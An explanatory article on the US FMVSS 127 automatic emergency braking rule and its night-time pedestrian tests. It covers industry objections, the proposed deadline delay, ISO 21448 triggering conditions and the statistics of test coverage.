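US law is due to require new vehicles to pass automatic braking tests in the dark. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA adopted in 2024, requires new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA justifies the tests in darkness by noting that 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The agency estimated that the whole rule would save at least 362 lives a year.

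In the dark tests, the car drives at up to 60 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing from the right, up to 55 km/h towards one standing in the road, and up to 65 km/h towards one walking ahead in the same direction. It must pass on low beams and again on high beams, with no more than 0.2 lux of light from other sources. Only the daylight tests include the scenarios where a child runs out from behind parked cars or an adult runs in from the left.

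The car must not touch the dummy. Because it has to pass on low beams, a maker can't rely on high beams that the driver may not have switched on. The US crossing test is run with almost no surrounding light, so it covers unlit roads, which Euro NCAP's crossing tests leave out.

The US rule requires automatic braking for pedestrians only between 10 and 73 km/h, so a car travelling at 100 km/h need not brake automatically for a pedestrian. At 73 km/h a car needs about 36 metres to stop, which is within the roughly 50 metres that low beams reach. Under the same assumptions, a car could stop within that range from up to about 88 km/h, so the rule's upper limit is somewhat lower than low-beam range alone would allow.

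### What the carmakers object to

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (the carmakers' trade association) and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to relax the rule. NHTSA (2024) made some technical corrections but rejected the main requests.

One request was to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, which would give a camera little extra time to detect the dummy. A car braking from 60 km/h that may touch the dummy at 10 km/h can detect it half a metre later than a car that must stop before contact. The car covers that distance in about 0.03 seconds, the time between two images at 30 images a second. The Alliance also pointed to NHTSA research in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 60 km/h, braking 0.15 seconds late turns a stop just short of the dummy into an impact at about 23 km/h, which is above the requested limit. To allow for this variation, makers would have to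 design the car to brake earlier, which requires earlier detection.

The petitioners also wanted several attempts at each test, with five passes out of seven as an example. NHTSA refused. The effect on a mediocre system would be large:

| Share of runs in which the car avoids the dummy | Chance of passing with one run | Chance of passing with five out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99.6% |
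| 70% | 70% | 65% |
| 60% | 60% | 42% |

In a single scenario, requiring five passes in seven runs rather than a single pass makes a poor car less likely to succeed and a good car more likely to. But a car is tested in many combinations of scenario, speed and headlamp setting. If there were 20 combinations with one run each, a car that avoids the dummy 95% of the time would pass them all only 36% of the time. If each combination required five passes in seven runs, it would pass them all 93% of the time. This supports the carmakers' concern about chance failures, although a car that hits the dummy in one run out of 20 is hardly safe.

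The Alliance questioned whether the rule is achievable, noting that only one car in NHTSA's tests of 2023 models could avoid a vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, and that it still failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that the law allows it to set standards that force makers to develop better technology, and that this car cost less than the average new one. It also cited rapid progress between the 2023 and 2024 model years, when the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% to 56%. Those figures do not show how well the vehicles avoid pedestrians in the dark.

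### Whether the 2029 deadline will hold

The rule gave most vehicle makers until 1 September 2029 to comply. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked a federal appeals court to review it. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reconsidered the rule, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. This is still a proposal, open for comment for 60 days after its official publication, although NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes it sound final. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change.

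NHTSA's main reason is that the systems in 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency has therefore moved closer to the carmakers' view of what is practicable. It also invited comments on false braking and on whether the requirements are achievable, so the tests could change as well as the date.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That figure is weak evidence that the delay is unnecessary, because it includes systems that could not pass the dark tests. A stronger argument is that, by NHTSA's own estimate, two more years of cars that need not comply would lead to roughly 700 more deaths over the time those cars stay on the road.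 The number would be lower if carmakers improve their systems anyway.

Buyers will also have to wait longer for official test results. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking to its consumer ratings from the 2026 model year, but postponed this to the 2027 model year (NHTSA, 2025).

### Light as a triggering condition

A developer whose car passes an official test must still look for other dangerous conditions. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, sets out how to do so. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. One example is a camera that works as designed but cannot distinguish a dark coat from a dark hedge. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip.

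The standard separates a weakness in the system from the *triggering condition* that exposes it. For example, a detector may have the weakness of recognising people mainly by their head and shoulders. This does no harm by day, but on an unlit road, low beams may light only a pedestrian's legs, so the car doesn't brake. The beam pattern is the triggering condition. Developers can retrain the detector, add a sensor, improve the headlamps or restrict where the system may operate.

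"Darkness" is usually too broad to be a useful triggering condition. In the IIHS experiment, the Mazda slowed for a dummy in black clothes on an unlit track but did not slow when the dummy wore reflective strips. An engineer who listed only "pedestrian at night" might have tested the first case and missed the second.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Testing shows how dangerous the known scenarios are. Developers can't write tests for conditions they haven't thought of, so they search for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving widely, studying crashes and varying conditions at random. The standard does not prescribe a light level or an acceptable miss rate, so developers have to set and justify their own.

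### From a design domain to coverage targets

The *operational design domain* limits the search to the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as "urban roads up to 60 km/h, day and night". To set lighting targets from it, developers first have to replace words like "night" with measurable ranges. They then divide these ranges into combinations and decide how many encounters each combination needs.

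The following small example has three light levels, three lamp conditions and four road users: pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and cars. Each cell shows which of the four Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol or FMVSS 127 can cover with a track test:

| Light from the surroundings | Own headlamps only | Plus oncoming headlamps | Plus flashing emergency lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twilight, about 100 lux | None | None | None |
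| Lit street, about 10 lux | Pedestrians | Pedestrians, on request | None |
| Unlit road, 1 lux or less | Pedestrians; the other three on request | None | None |

Official track tests cover only 6 of the 36 combinations, and 4 of those are tested only if Euro NCAP requests it. Carmakers' field data may cover more, but outsiders cannot check it.

How many encounters a combination needs depends on the miss rate that the developer will accept. If a detector misses a share p of road users, the chance that it detects n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, it must therefore detect

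n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

road users without a miss. For a miss rate of 1%, that is about 300. They must be separate encounters, because 300 images of the same cyclist are not 300 independent tests. The night scenes in the Waymo Open validation set contain perhaps a dozen cyclists. Even if a detector found all twelve, it might still miss one in five on the road.

Each further condition multiplies the total:

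| Condition added | Options | Combinations | Encounters needed at 300 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, lamps and road user | 3 × 3 × 4 | 36 | 10,800 |
| High or low beams | 2 | 72 | 21,600 |
| Clothing or paint | 4 | 288 | 86,400 |
| Speed | 3 | 864 | 259,200 |
| Wet or dry road | 2 | 1,728 | 518,400 |

This still leaves out distance, low sun, the type of lamp and the condition of the windscreen. The number of Euro NCAP test cases grows in the same way. One scenario, in which the car ahead brakes, used to have four cases. It now has eleven speed combinations and seven impact positions, or up to 77 cases before adding a robustness layer.

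Developers can shorten the list by testing every pair of options at least once instead of every full combination. In this example, about 20 well-chosen tests would be enough. This method can miss problems that occur only when three conditions combine, such as a cyclist in dark clothes in front of oncoming headlamps, so developers need to add such combinations using what they know about how cameras fail.

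They can also set higher targets for combinations that are common or especially dangerous. Frequency alone is a poor guide because a rare combination may cause many of the deaths. Rare combinations are also expensive to record. If a fleet meets a cyclist beside a flashing police car on an unlit road once every 100,000 kilometres, it would have to drive 30 million kilometres to collect 300 encounters. Staging the scene on a track or in a simulator is far cheaper, but the dummy must look like a cyclist to the detector, and simulated lamps must produce realistic flare.
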